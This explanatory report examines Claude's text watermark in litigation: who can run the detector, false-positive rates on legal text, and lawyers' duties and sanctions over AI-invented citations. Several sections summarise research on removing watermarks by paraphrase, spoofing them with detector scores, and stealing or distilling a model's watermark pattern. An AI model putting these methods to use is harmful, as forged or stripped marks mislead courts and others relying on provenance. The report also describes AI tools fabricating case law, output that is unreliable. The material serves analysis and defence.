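As enacted in 2024, California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942) requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio that their systems create, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting such content. Neither requirement mentions text, so the act's wording does not support Edwards's statement that large platforms will have to watermark AI-generated text and offer a free tool for detecting the watermark. The confusion may come from the act's definition of a generative AI system, which includes systems that produce text.

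The act as enacted therefore does not give a lawyer in California a right to a free detector for Claude's text. The legislature amended the act in 2025, so anyone who relies on it should read the current version of the code.

### Who can run the detector

Anthropic offers its text detector only in a private preview. The eligible groups are regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected businesses can also use it if they need to check the marks on their own Claude output to comply with the Act, but Anthropic does not list courts or law firms.

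The list only gives examples, however, so a judge or law firm could still apply through Anthropic's request form and might cite the Code's promise of access for experts with a legitimate need. A prosecutor may count as law enforcement. A university expert hired by one of the parties could apply as an independent researcher, although an expert paid by a litigant is not obviously independent. A law firm that runs its own product on Claude might get access as a business, but that access is meant for checking the firm's own output, not an opponent's brief.

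Even a researcher who studies the watermark may have to wait for access. Desyatirikov asked for it while auditing Claude and had to work without it.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic told Business Insider in August that it would release a free detection service that anyone could use. The investor Bill Gurley had objected that a company becomes "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if only it can read the mark. In early December the service was still in private preview, though Anthropic says it plans to widen access. Its free Claude Content Checker is open to everyone but reads only the Content Credentials in files.

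OpenAI also restricts access to its text detector. Researchers and expert organisations can apply to use it, and the company decides case by case. The detector reports only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark. Rijo quotes OpenAI as saying it keeps the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

### What a public detector would cost

Security is the other common reason for keeping a detector private. Someone with unlimited access could keep editing a marked text until it passed as unmarked. They could also edit a text the AI never wrote until it tested as marked, which is called spoofing.

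Milis and colleagues measured how much a detector would help with either. They used a small open model to write marked answers to 1,000 open-ended questions, with an average length of 360 tokens, and took human answers to such questions as the texts to spoof. They then attacked both without a detector, with a detector that answers only yes or no, and with one that shows a score for every token. For Aaronson's rule with a single key, the attacks succeeded at these rates:

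| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Detector with token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the mark by rewording the whole text | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removing the mark by changing 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Spoofing by changing 10% of the words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

The yes-or-no detector helped attackers only a little, because rewording already worked most of the time without it. Its main use was to show them when they could stop. Token scores helped far more, and made practical the spoofing that had been almost impossible without them. A detector that gives one overall p-value, the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high, was about as risky as one that shows every token's score.

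A judge would want to know how strong a detection result is, but a score that shows this is also the kind of output that helps attackers most. A yes-or-no answer is safer to publish, but it doesn't show whether a text barely passed the threshold or passed it easily. A provider could give the public only a yes or no, and disclose the score in a particular case under a protective order.

Milis and colleagues propose another compromise, a watermark with two keys, where each token's random numbers come from one key or the other. The provider releases a detector for one key and keeps the other key secret. People who use the public detector to tamper with a text change its score under the public key much more than its score under the secret one, and the provider can see the mismatch. In tests, the strongest spoofing attack worked on almost all the texts, but the provider's check caught most of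 them.

The public detector would detect only half of the signal, against the same amount of chance variation. As in the green-list example, this means it would need roughly four times as much text to reach the same score, so it might work on a long brief but fail on a letter. It would still help opposing counsel, who currently can't run any test.

### An audit without the key

Outsiders can still look for signs of a watermark in the model's behaviour, as Desyatirikov did with the 40-digit numbers and the four fruits. Several earlier attempts had failed. The first used an existing test, in which a model has to copy a sentence and complete it with a random word from a short list. Desyatirikov confirmed that the test worked on an open model with SynthID-Text, then tried it on Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. It found no sign of a watermark in any of ten configurations, although Anthropic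 lists Fable as marked.

Anthropic may still be right, because the test could miss a working watermark. SynthID-Text doesn't mark words that follow a repeated run of tokens, and Claude's software may count the user's request when it looks for repeats. If so, when Claude copies a sentence from the request, it will add an unmarked word exactly where the test looks for the mark. When Desyatirikov built this variant on the open model, the test failed to detect the watermark even though it was still active. It is unknown whether Claude works this way.

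Two redesigned tests gave false positives, one on an open model that had no watermark and the other on Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had not yet marked. In both cases, the test's instructions to the model had changed which words it preferred.

The final version, with the numbers and fruits, avoided both problems on Claude's unmarked models. It showed Claude each number with spaces between the digits and asked for the number without the spaces, so Claude had to compose the sequence instead of copying it. This version produced the shift of 57 percentage points on Fable, compared with 7 on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5.

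Desyatirikov had set the conditions for a positive finding in advance. Fable's result passed the main statistical test, but the plan also required that refusals not cluster around particular numbers, and they did. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and in the first round the refusals ranged from 78 for one final digit to 177 for another. Uneven refusals could have produced a pattern without any watermark, by removing some kinds of answer more often than others. Under the plan, the finding was therefore "inconclusive". The statistical result also depended on how the random variation was estimated, and a second accepted method would have put it just short of the usual 5% standard.

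No model refused in the follow-up on 8 November, after Anthropic had started watermarking Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's preference for one of the fruits now correlated with Fable's at 0.86 across the nine final digits. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which had the watermark from launch, showed a similar pattern. A shared key would explain this pattern, which is hard to explain by refusals or by one model's preference for a fruit. Only Haiku 4.5 still showed no such pattern, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why.

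No one can use this method to test a brief, because a brief is a single existing text and the method relies on many new answers to artificial requests. Desyatirikov needed thousands of them, including 4,965 from Fable in the main run alone.

Anthropic says the watermark can't identify a user or an organisation. Law firms may care more about this claim, and no experiment of this kind can check it. Nemecek and colleagues explain that a provider could identify customers without adding anything to the text, by giving each one a different key and later trying the keys to see which fits. They do not allege that Anthropic does so, and the published SynthID-Text method contains no information about users. But an outsider can't tell whether a provider gives each customer a different key.

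Nemecek and colleagues call for accredited auditors who could inspect how a provider assigns and stores its keys, sets the strength of the watermark and calibrates the detector. Without such an audit, a firm that worries about confidentiality can rely only on Anthropic's assurance that the mark cannot be traced to the firm. It could ask Anthropic to include that assurance in its contract.

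## Interpreting a positive or a negative result

If someone with access to Anthropic's detector tests the lawyer's brief and gets a positive result, or hit, Claude probably chose some of the words. A hit doesn't establish most of what a judge wants to know about the brief.

### What a hit leaves open

A positive result for the whole brief doesn't show which sentences came from Claude. Under the green-list formula, a 25-token sentence with 62% green tokens has a z-score of 1.2, and about one in nine unwatermarked sentences would score at least that high. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, an explainer from a technology publisher, therefore lists "Which sentence came from AI?" among the questions a watermark check can't reliably answer. Testing long passages separately can narrow the search to a section of the brief, but rarely to a single line.

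Holland & Hart add that a mark doesn't establish who developed the argument, did the research or exercised legal judgment. One lawyer may spend a week working out why a precedent doesn't apply, then have Claude turn their notes into paragraphs, which will be heavily marked. Another may get the whole argument from Claude and write it up from memory, and that text will have no mark.

A hit also doesn't show whether the cited cases exist. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude’s Watermarks and their Legal Sector Impact* makes this point about hallucinations, the false information that AI models make up. Claude chooses words the same way in false sentences as in true ones, so someone has to look up the authorities whatever the test result.

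Some people also read the mark as a claim of ownership. According to Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, the head of the AI company Writer said the mark in effect treats Claude's text as belonging to Anthropic. Bergmann replied that neither American nor EU law lets an AI be an author for copyright purposes. A company could still claim rights by contract, but Anthropic states that the watermark doesn't change a user's rights under its terms.

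### Did Claude draft the text or only proofread it?

Lawyers received advice in August 2026 that looks contradictory. Holland & Hart warned that proofreading and drafting may leave the same type of signature, while Anthropic said that light corrections may leave too little to detect.

Claude uses the same key whether it replaces one word or writes ten pages, so the type of mark is the same. A small edit may contain too little of the mark to detect, because a detector reports a hit only when enough of the words fit the pattern.

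A clear hit is therefore some evidence against a lawyer who says that Claude corrected only the commas. It isn't proof, because the hit may be false, or Claude may have rewritten more than the lawyer asked for or noticed. If the lawyer kept both the draft they gave Claude and the text it returned, comparing the two will show what Claude changed much better than the score can.

Once Claude has chosen enough words, the score can't show whether it drafted the document or edited it. At the green-list rates used so far, a document of 2,000 tokens needs about 750 marked free choices to reach a z of 4. These could be what remains of a Claude draft that a lawyer mostly rewrote, or the changes Claude made while smoothing a lawyer's own draft. Every calls these opposite cases, and they are opposite in terms of authorship, but the detector would give them the same score.

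Some uses of Claude may leave no watermark in the text. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* gives the example of a tool that adds headings or converts a file without regenerating the sentences. Anthropic hasn't addressed this case, but it is sound to infer from how watermarks work that there is nothing to mark if Claude chose no words.

### How many hits are false?

The share of positive results that are correct depends partly on how many of the tested documents contain marked text, so a false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 99% of positive results are correct.

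Take some invented figures. A court tests 1,000 filings, of which 300 contain marked text. The detector finds 70% of the marked filings and wrongly flags 1% of the unmarked ones. The second column repeats the calculation for a court where only 50 of the filings contain marked text:

| | 300 marked filings | 50 marked filings |
|---|---|---|
| Marked filings detected | 210 | 35 |
| Unmarked filings wrongly flagged | 7 | 9.5 on average |
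| Share of hits that are false | 3% | 21% |
| Marked filings missed | 90 | 15 |
| All negative results | 783 | 955.5 on average |
| Share of negatives that contain marked text | 11% | 1.6% |

Both courts use the same detector, but about one positive result in 31 is false in the first court, compared with about one in five in the second. A lawyer in the second court who receives a letter about a positive result has a substantial chance of being wrongly accused.

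Odds make the same calculation easier to apply to a single case. The detector flags 70% of marked filings and 1% of unmarked ones, so a hit multiplies the odds that a filing is marked by 70. In the first court, the odds rise from 3:7 to 30:1. In the second, they rise from 1:19 to about 3.7:1.

A judge should base the starting odds that a brief contains marked text on what is already known about that brief. If the lawyer's firm licenses a product that runs on Claude, and its logs record a session on the day of drafting, marked text was likely before the test and a positive result is little surprise. If a clerk tests every filing, with no other reason for suspicion, the court needs to consider how common marked text is in its filings.

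The table counts marked text, not misconduct. The 210 correct hits in the first court would include text from lawyers who disclosed their use of Claude and from lawyers whose judges never asked about it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can replace the invented rates with real ones. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published nothing on false positives or false negatives, and Anthropic's support page still had no figures in early December. The company can also choose its false positive rate to some extent because, as BLOPIG explains, raising the detector's threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

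### Do stated error rates hold on legal text?

Even a published false-positive rate might not apply to a brief. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how often watermark detectors with an advertised rate of 1% wrongly flag unmarked text. For each method, they tested 1,000 random keys on the first 1,000 tokens of documents from various collections, usually 10,000 documents from each. One collection, FreeLaw, consists of American court opinions.

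They tested two detectors for SynthID-Text. The simpler one averages the tournament scores. The other, called the Bayesian detector, is a trained program that weighs the scores to judge whether a text is marked. They also rebuilt OpenAI's textGrain from its technical report. The table gives the average share of unmarked documents that each detector wrongly flagged, after the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary web pages:

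| Unmarked text | SynthID-Text, Bayesian | SynthID-Text, averaging | textGrain, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1.12% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Wikipedia | 0.40% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Patent texts | 1.29% | 1.01% | 0.99% |
| Enron emails | 10.69% | 1.00% | 0.99% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.41% | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| Court opinions | 20.76% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Python code | 34.12% | 0.99% | 1.00% |

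The Bayesian detector wrongly flagged about one court opinion in five. Changing the key wouldn't have helped, because all 1,000 keys flagged more than 1.5% of the opinions.

The cause is the way engineers set the threshold. For the averaging detector, a formula gives the scores that unmarked text should reach by chance. No such formula exists for the Bayesian detector, so engineers run it on a sample of unmarked text and put the threshold where 1% of the sample exceeds it. This works as long as later documents resemble the sample, and court opinions evidently don't resemble web pages closely enough. The threshold also goes out of date. When the researchers set it on one year's web text and tested it on text from later years, the Bayesian detector got worse faster than any other text detector in the study.

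In the first hypothetical court, a false positive rate of 20.76% would produce about 145 false hits alongside the 210 correct ones, so 41% of all hits would be false. In the second court, 85% of all hits would be false.

These figures aren't error rates for Claude's watermark, because Dao and colleagues couldn't examine Anthropic's detector. They suspect that it is a version of the Bayesian detector, since the *Nature* paper concentrates on that one, but they couldn't confirm this. A provider could also set its threshold using court opinions, which should bring the rate for similar opinions back to about 1%. The first 1,000 tokens of an opinion often include the caption and the names of counsel, so the argument section of a brief might give a different result.

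The study still undermines the common reassurance that false positives on human writing are unlikely. United Nations University, citing the writer Sean Goedecke, reasoned that a person would have to reproduce a specific pattern by accident. That is a good reason to expect unmarked text to score low, but the number of false positives also depends on the detector's threshold, which can be wrong for legal documents. Anyone who relies on an error rate for a brief needs to know which detector it belongs to and what kind of unmarked text the provider measured it on.

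#### One key for every document

Even when a detector has a formula for its false positive rate, the formula usually guarantees only the average over all possible keys, and a provider may use one key for everything. Dao and colleagues give the example of a detector that never flags human text with 90% of keys but flags 10% of it with the rest. The average false positive rate is 1%, but a provider that happened to draw one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%.

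In their tests of the green-list method on web pages, about one key in ten was bad in a milder sense, flagging more than 1.5% of the pages. The method looks only at the preceding token, and "the" precedes many words. If a key makes common nouns green after "the", it raises the score of almost any English text.

textGrain and the averaging version of SynthID-Text both use the four preceding tokens, and the same four tokens seldom recur across ordinary documents. Under the formula, fewer than 1% of their keys were bad on court opinions, compared with about 4% on Python code, where files share licence headers and templates.

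Contracts drafted from the same form share text. If an unmarked arbitration clause happens to match the pattern set by Anthropic's watermark key, it will match in every contract that contains it word for word. Ten positive results on contracts from the same form would then be much weaker evidence of watermarking than ten on unrelated documents.

Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold to protect against bad keys. To keep the false-positive rate to 1%, the detector would flag only texts with a p-value of 0.0025% or less by the formula. No key was bad under this rule. The averaging detector then found 93.4% of marked texts of 1,000 tokens, down from 97.8%, and the loss was greater for shorter texts. The rule can't be used with the Bayesian detector, which has no formula for p-values.

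### Correct hits on innocent documents

A positive result can be correct and still mislead, because watermarked text can get into a document whose author didn't use Claude. The false positive rate excludes these cases because the detector made no error.

Quotation is the simplest way for watermarked text to get into a lawyer's brief. If opposing counsel wrote a letter with Claude and the brief quotes three paragraphs of it, those paragraphs carry the watermark. Quotations from a client's email or an expert's report can also bring in watermarked text. Whoever runs the test should remove the quotations first.

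Templates are harder to deal with, because lawyers don't put standard clauses in quotation marks. Artificial Lawyer points out that a large contract may contain only a few AI-generated clauses, and that later contracts may reuse them. If an associate has Claude draft an indemnity clause in September 2026 and saves it in the firm's template bank, contracts that other people assemble in 2029 could contain watermarked text as a result.

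Adapting a watermarked clause doesn't necessarily remove the watermark. In the published version of SynthID-Text, replacing one token affects the watermark only at that token and at most the next four, so changing the parties' names in a long clause leaves most of it intact. One short clause is unlikely to make a whole lease test positive, but a template that Claude largely drafted could.

If a firm can show that a clause was already in its templates in 2024, before Claude had a watermark, a positive result on that clause alone is probably false.

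A contract may also contain several companies' watermarks if people drafted its clauses with different models. Anthropic and OpenAI could then both correctly report a positive result for the same contract.

A watermark can also come from a colleague's use of AI. A partner may write a section by hand and send it to an associate, who has Claude tighten it before filing. The partner may then sincerely but mistakenly say that no AI touched the section. Translation has a similar effect, as with the French witness whose statement Claude translated into English. Anthropic's support page also mentions summaries and file conversions.

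So a lawyer who gets an unexpected hit should find out where each passage came from before denying that anyone used AI.

### Forged watermarks

Someone could also create a hit on purpose by spoofing the watermark. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) considers spoofing particularly consequential where people use detections to attribute text to a model or check compliance with a rule. Courts may want to use detections for both purposes. A study for the European Commission (2026) counts how hard a watermark is to learn and forge as part of its reliability.

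Someone can forge a watermark without having its key. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024), researchers at ETH Zurich used the answers of watermarked models to estimate which words the watermark favoured in which contexts, then steered another model towards those words. They spent less than $50 on queries and had no access to a detector, but their texts passed as watermarked more than 80% of the time. They attacked green-list watermarks, including a version that other researchers had thought safe.

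Forging a watermark is harder when the text must also be well written. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested a later attack on a green-list watermark. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forged texts, but only 47% to 64% both passed the detector and met an automated standard of writing quality. The attack also required information about the model's token probabilities, which a provider can withhold.

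SynthID-Text may also be vulnerable to forgery. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on text from a larger watermarked one. The small model learned the watermark's pattern, and the researchers used the difference between its behaviour before and after training to forge the mark. They report that this worked on green-list watermarks and on sampling-based ones, the group that includes SynthID-Text. They used small open models in a laboratory, and none of these three experiments involved Claude.

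This inheritance can also happen by accident. If a legal vendor trained its own model on Claude's answers, that model's text might carry a faint version of Claude's watermark even though Claude wrote none of it. It is unknown whether the trace would be strong enough to flag a single brief.

United Nations University concludes that someone could in principle make genuine human writing test positive cheaply and on demand. However, Jovanović and colleagues could put a watermark on an existing text only by paraphrasing it. In tests by Milis and colleagues, spoofing by changing just 10% of the words almost never worked without a detector that revealed detailed scores. A forger trying to frame a brief's author therefore has to change much of its wording, and the author's own copy would expose the changes.

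Asking Claude to rewrite someone else's text is a much easier way to put Claude's mark on it than stealing the pattern, and the mark would be genuine. Stealing the pattern is mainly useful for text that Claude would refuse to write, or for producing forgeries in bulk.

Forgery is therefore an unlikely explanation for a hit on a brief that counsel signed and filed. It deserves more attention when a document's origin is disputed, as with an anonymous memo or a letter that the supposed author denies writing. A hit on such a document can't show who used Claude, or whether someone later ran the text through Claude to discredit the document.

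### What a negative result supports

A negative result means the detector didn't find enough of the pattern in the text it received. Anthropic's support page lists reasons why text from Claude may not test positive. The passage may be too short to contain enough free choices. Someone may have edited or paraphrased it heavily, whether to improve it or to remove the mark. The model may not have been marked yet when it wrote the text, or, for six older models, someone may have changed the sampling settings.

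Mixed authorship is the most likely reason for conflicting results on the lawyer's brief. As in the earlier example, opposing counsel could test Claude's 1,000 words and get a positive result while the lawyer tests the full document and gets a negative one, and neither test would be faulty.

A detector can also miss the watermark if another tool has translated Claude's text, because translation replaces the words that made up the pattern. According to Every, Google says translation can greatly reduce confidence in a SynthID-Text result. Every also reports that in a 2024 study of three other watermarks, detection after translation was sometimes close to guesswork.

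A negative result can be useful evidence when the detector is good at finding marks in the kind of document at hand, so United Nations University's statement that absence of a mark rules almost nothing out is too strong. In the first invented court, 30% of the filings contained marked text, and a negative result reduced the probability that a filing was one of them to 11%. If the detector found 95% of marked filings, a negative result would reduce that probability to about 2%, but if it found only 20%, the probability would still be 26%. A negative result on a long, lightly edited argument is therefore real evidence that a model known to be marked didn't write it, but a negative result on a two-paragraph letter is very weak evidence.

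Even a perfect detector for Claude's watermark couldn't show that a person wrote the brief. The lawyer might have drafted all of it with an American ChatGPT account, which adds no watermark by default, or with an open model on the firm's own server. Anthropic's detector would correctly find no watermark in either case.

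## What lawyers answer for, and what that does to their incentives

The lawyer who signs the 3,000-word brief is responsible for all of it, including the 1,000 words from Claude. The rules of procedure and professional conduct make no exception for software-generated text, so no watermark result can relieve the lawyer of that responsibility.

### What a signature certifies

In US federal courts, the main duty comes from Rule 11(b). A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that it has no improper purpose, such as harassment. The lawyer also certifies that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the paper's legal contentions, and that evidence supports its factual contentions or probably will.

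The rule, which CounselStack reproduces, covers "later advocating" a paper as well as signing or filing it. A lawyer who learns that a case cited in a brief doesn't exist, but still relies on the brief at a later hearing, certifies it again, this time knowing the certification is false.

Under an older version of the rule, the signature also certified that the signer had read the paper. According to the notes in Crushendo's *Rule 11*, the drafting committee removed those words as unnecessary because the other duties obviously require a lawyer to read a paper before filing it.

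A court that finds a violation may sanction the lawyer, the law firm or the client, but only enough to deter a repetition. Florida Justice explains that an opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion and wait 21 days, during which the lawyer can withdraw or correct the filing. A judge who raises the problem and orders the lawyer to explain doesn't have to allow the 21 days.

### The professional rules and Opinion 512

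Lawyers also answer to their state's rules of professional conduct and can lose their licences for breaking them. Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026) explains that nearly every state has adopted some version of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, so the rules vary in wording but seldom in substance. In July 2024 the association applied the rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, but courts and state bars often cite it. UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* lists competence, confidentiality, candour, supervision and fees among the opinion's main themes.

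The duty of competence requires lawyers to check what the tool produces. Opinion 512 sets no fixed amount of checking, because that "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task" (quoted in Vaquill, 2026). For example, checking a paragraph about a precedent requires reading the precedent, which a corrected comma does not. Techdirt adds that clients hire lawyers for their judgment. A brief with perfect citations can still fall short if the lawyer let the software choose the argument.

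The duty of confidentiality requires lawyers to know what a tool does with the information they give it. A positive watermark result could prompt someone to check this for a document, but it couldn't show what happened to the information, because the mark is the same whether the lawyer used a product the firm had vetted or a personal account it had forbidden.

Under the duty of candour, lawyers must not make false statements of law or fact to a court, and must correct any they have made. Lawyers also answer for the people they supervise, and under Opinion 512 a firm's managers must set clear policies on which uses of AI they permit.

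Lawyers who use AI tools may bill only for the time they actually spend, according to Briefpoint, which sells drafting software to law firms. If a memo would take six hours by hand at $400 an hour but takes two with Claude, including checking, the lawyer may bill $800, not $2,400. The opinion also warns that an unchanged flat fee may be unreasonable when a tool has made the work much quicker.

LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the opinion for accepting that lawyers may use AI, but criticizes its position on fees. The billing rule does give the lawyer in the example a reason to keep quiet about how the memo was produced, because working faster loses the lawyer $1,600 unless other paying work fills the four hours.

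### England and Canada

English law reaches much the same result through lawyers' duties to the court. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research. That November, in *Munir*, the Upper Tribunal dealt with a lawyer who had cited one invented case and misrepresented four others, and the matter ended in a referral to the regulator, according to the researcher Charlotin's public database.

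Some lawyers may not notice that they are using AI. In the autumn of 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. *The Guardian* understood that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search, according to a report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

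Since December 2024, Ontario, Canada, has required every factum, the written argument in a civil case, to include a signed statement that the lawyer is satisfied the authorities cited are authentic. This applies however the lawyer found them. In *Small Moves Canada v. Garner*, a British Columbia tribunal found in November 2025 that a lawyer had cited a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" that does not exist. Charlotin records that the tribunal declined to consider the point.

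### Three kinds of court order

Many American judges have added disclosure or certification requirements to these general duties, while others rely on the existing rules. The value of a watermark depends on which approach the judge takes.

#### Disclosure

Courts often impose disclosure on someone who has already filed false citations. In April 2025 Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered Daniel An, who was preparing his own motions in *An v. Archblock*, to attach a sworn statement to any later filing he prepared with generative AI, as Law360 reported in *Vice Chancellor Warns Plaintiff Over AI-Generated Filings* (2025). The court's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025) defines generative AI broadly, as models or tools that generate new content. Magistrate Judge Mitchell went further and ordered a plaintiff to name the tool, highlight the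 passages it had prepared and swear that they were accurate, according to Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks these orders.

If a judge had made an order like Mitchell's in the lawyer's case, the lawyer would have to highlight the 1,000 words. Detecting a watermark in an unhighlighted passage would then be evidence that the lawyer had breached the order, even if every sentence in the passage was true. Holland & Hart has this use in mind when it suggests watermarking could become "an audit tool, but not an authorship test".

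#### Certification

The federal District of Nebraska requires a certificate with every brief. As Ropes & Gray gives the wording, the filer must state either that no generative AI program was used in drafting the brief or that a human signatory verified all the generated text, including the citations. Only the second statement would be true for the lawyer in the example. A positive watermark test could expose a false statement that no AI was used, but not a false statement that someone had checked the text, and that check is what protects the court.

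The certificate matters even when the brief is accurate. Ropes & Gray also describes a case in which Judge Gerrard refused to strike a plaintiff's brief because it contained no substantive misstatement of law. But the judge warned that using AI again without a certification could lead to sanctions.

A newer type of rule doesn't mention software. In 2026 one state amended its court rules to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). That requirement applies whether a bad citation came from a chatbot or an associate.

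#### Existing rules

In March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court held that its existing rules could deal with fictitious authority "whether through generative AI or not", as quoted by Vaquill. The case, *Prososki v. Regan*, was a divorce appeal in which the husband's brief contained numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations. The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI but declined to adopt one.

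A Nebraska lawyer must attach an AI certificate to a brief in the federal trial court but may not need one in the state's highest court. Under existing rules alone, a watermark in the brief has almost no legal significance by itself.

The Nebraska Supreme Court applied the same approach in *State v. Smith* on 4 December 2026. A criminal appeal brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer couldn't explain them but said generative AI had not written that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel, without deciding where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that a commercial tracker still listed the case as an AI incident.

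### What courts have punished

Courts have fined lawyers for invented citations since at least June 2023, the date of *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous. The cases from autumn 2026 show more about how judges treat the lawyer's conduct afterwards.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January. Five days later, the defendants pointed out that it contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. The next day Richard Rollo, the lawyer who had signed the brief, admitted that an AI tool had revised the text and that no one had properly verified the result. He attributed this to a paralegal's review.

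The corrected brief removed the quotation marks but kept the false propositions. For example, it still cited *Perconti* for the idea that fiduciaries' financial interests almost always match those of the companies they serve. That case is about using company money for personal benefit and contains no such idea. Rollo then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court.

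In a July order to show cause, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Vice Chancellor Will wrote that using AI is "not inherently problematic" if the lawyer verifies the output. But she wrote that a lawyer cannot delegate the duties of candour and reasonable inquiry to a paralegal, much less to a program. The opponents were also right to go straight to the court, because there was nothing to negotiate about false citations.

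The court ordered Rollo to state under oath who had entered the prompts, how the output got into the brief and what the cite-checkers did. Without using a detector, the court learned far more about the brief from these answers than it could have from a watermark.

On 13 November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had been testing a tool the firm had not approved for general use. Under the Delaware rule, a firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Will accepted the firm's written policy and the training completed by more than 200 employees as exceptional circumstances. That gives firms a good reason to write policies and hold training, but nobody opened *Perconti* despite both.

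In September a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and made the lawyer pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. The lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The plaintiffs, who may have had nothing to do with the citations, lost their chosen lawyer.

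In October a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found his false AI citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* also reports that he had given them "the runaround" when they tried to collect the money directly, and that the judge had already ended the case by ruling against his side as a sanction.

The facts match *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered a default judgment in February against a defendant whose lawyer had kept filing unchecked AI text despite warnings. When the judge asked for an explanation, the lawyer gave many answers, "only a few of which were true", in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). He argued, among other things, that only 14 of the 60 cases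 he cited were hallucinations, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*.

A court may be more lenient with a lawyer who received a brief late and accepted responsibility for it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility.

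#### How many cases there are

The usual count of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases from around the world by 23 November 2026. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712.

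The number of new cases has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 in the fourth by late November and mostly credits better AI models. He considers hallucinations a fairly small problem overall. (Charlotin also offers an automated reference checker, though someone selling a cure would have more to gain from calling the disease serious.)

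The total includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished, though people often misread it as a count of punished lawyers. Vaquill, which sells legal data to companies that build legal AI, analysed the database as it stood on 12 October. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries recorded a professional sanction, and some of the rest recorded no more than a warning. Among the 158 entries with a dollar figure, the median was $3,000 and the highest was $110,204.

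American lawyers accounted for 207 entries in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date, so their total already exceeds last year's despite the recent decline. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so a rate can't be calculated from these figures.

England has far fewer known cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 by late October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), but his count includes suspected cases and covers the whole UK over several years.

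### Why a lawyer might hide AI use

None of the sanctions above was for using AI itself. Lawyers still have reasons to conceal their use of it, and Artificial Lawyer set out several when Claude's watermark appeared. Some clients forbid AI on their matters. Others accept it but want a lower price because the work is easier. A judge may dislike AI so much that they view a correct brief less favorably.

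Reputation is another reason. In *Can Your Work Survive Disclosure?*, Ramirez mentions an author who lost a book deal worth more than $2 million in August 2026 on the mere suspicion of AI use. A lawyer whose clients pay for craftsmanship might fear a similar loss.

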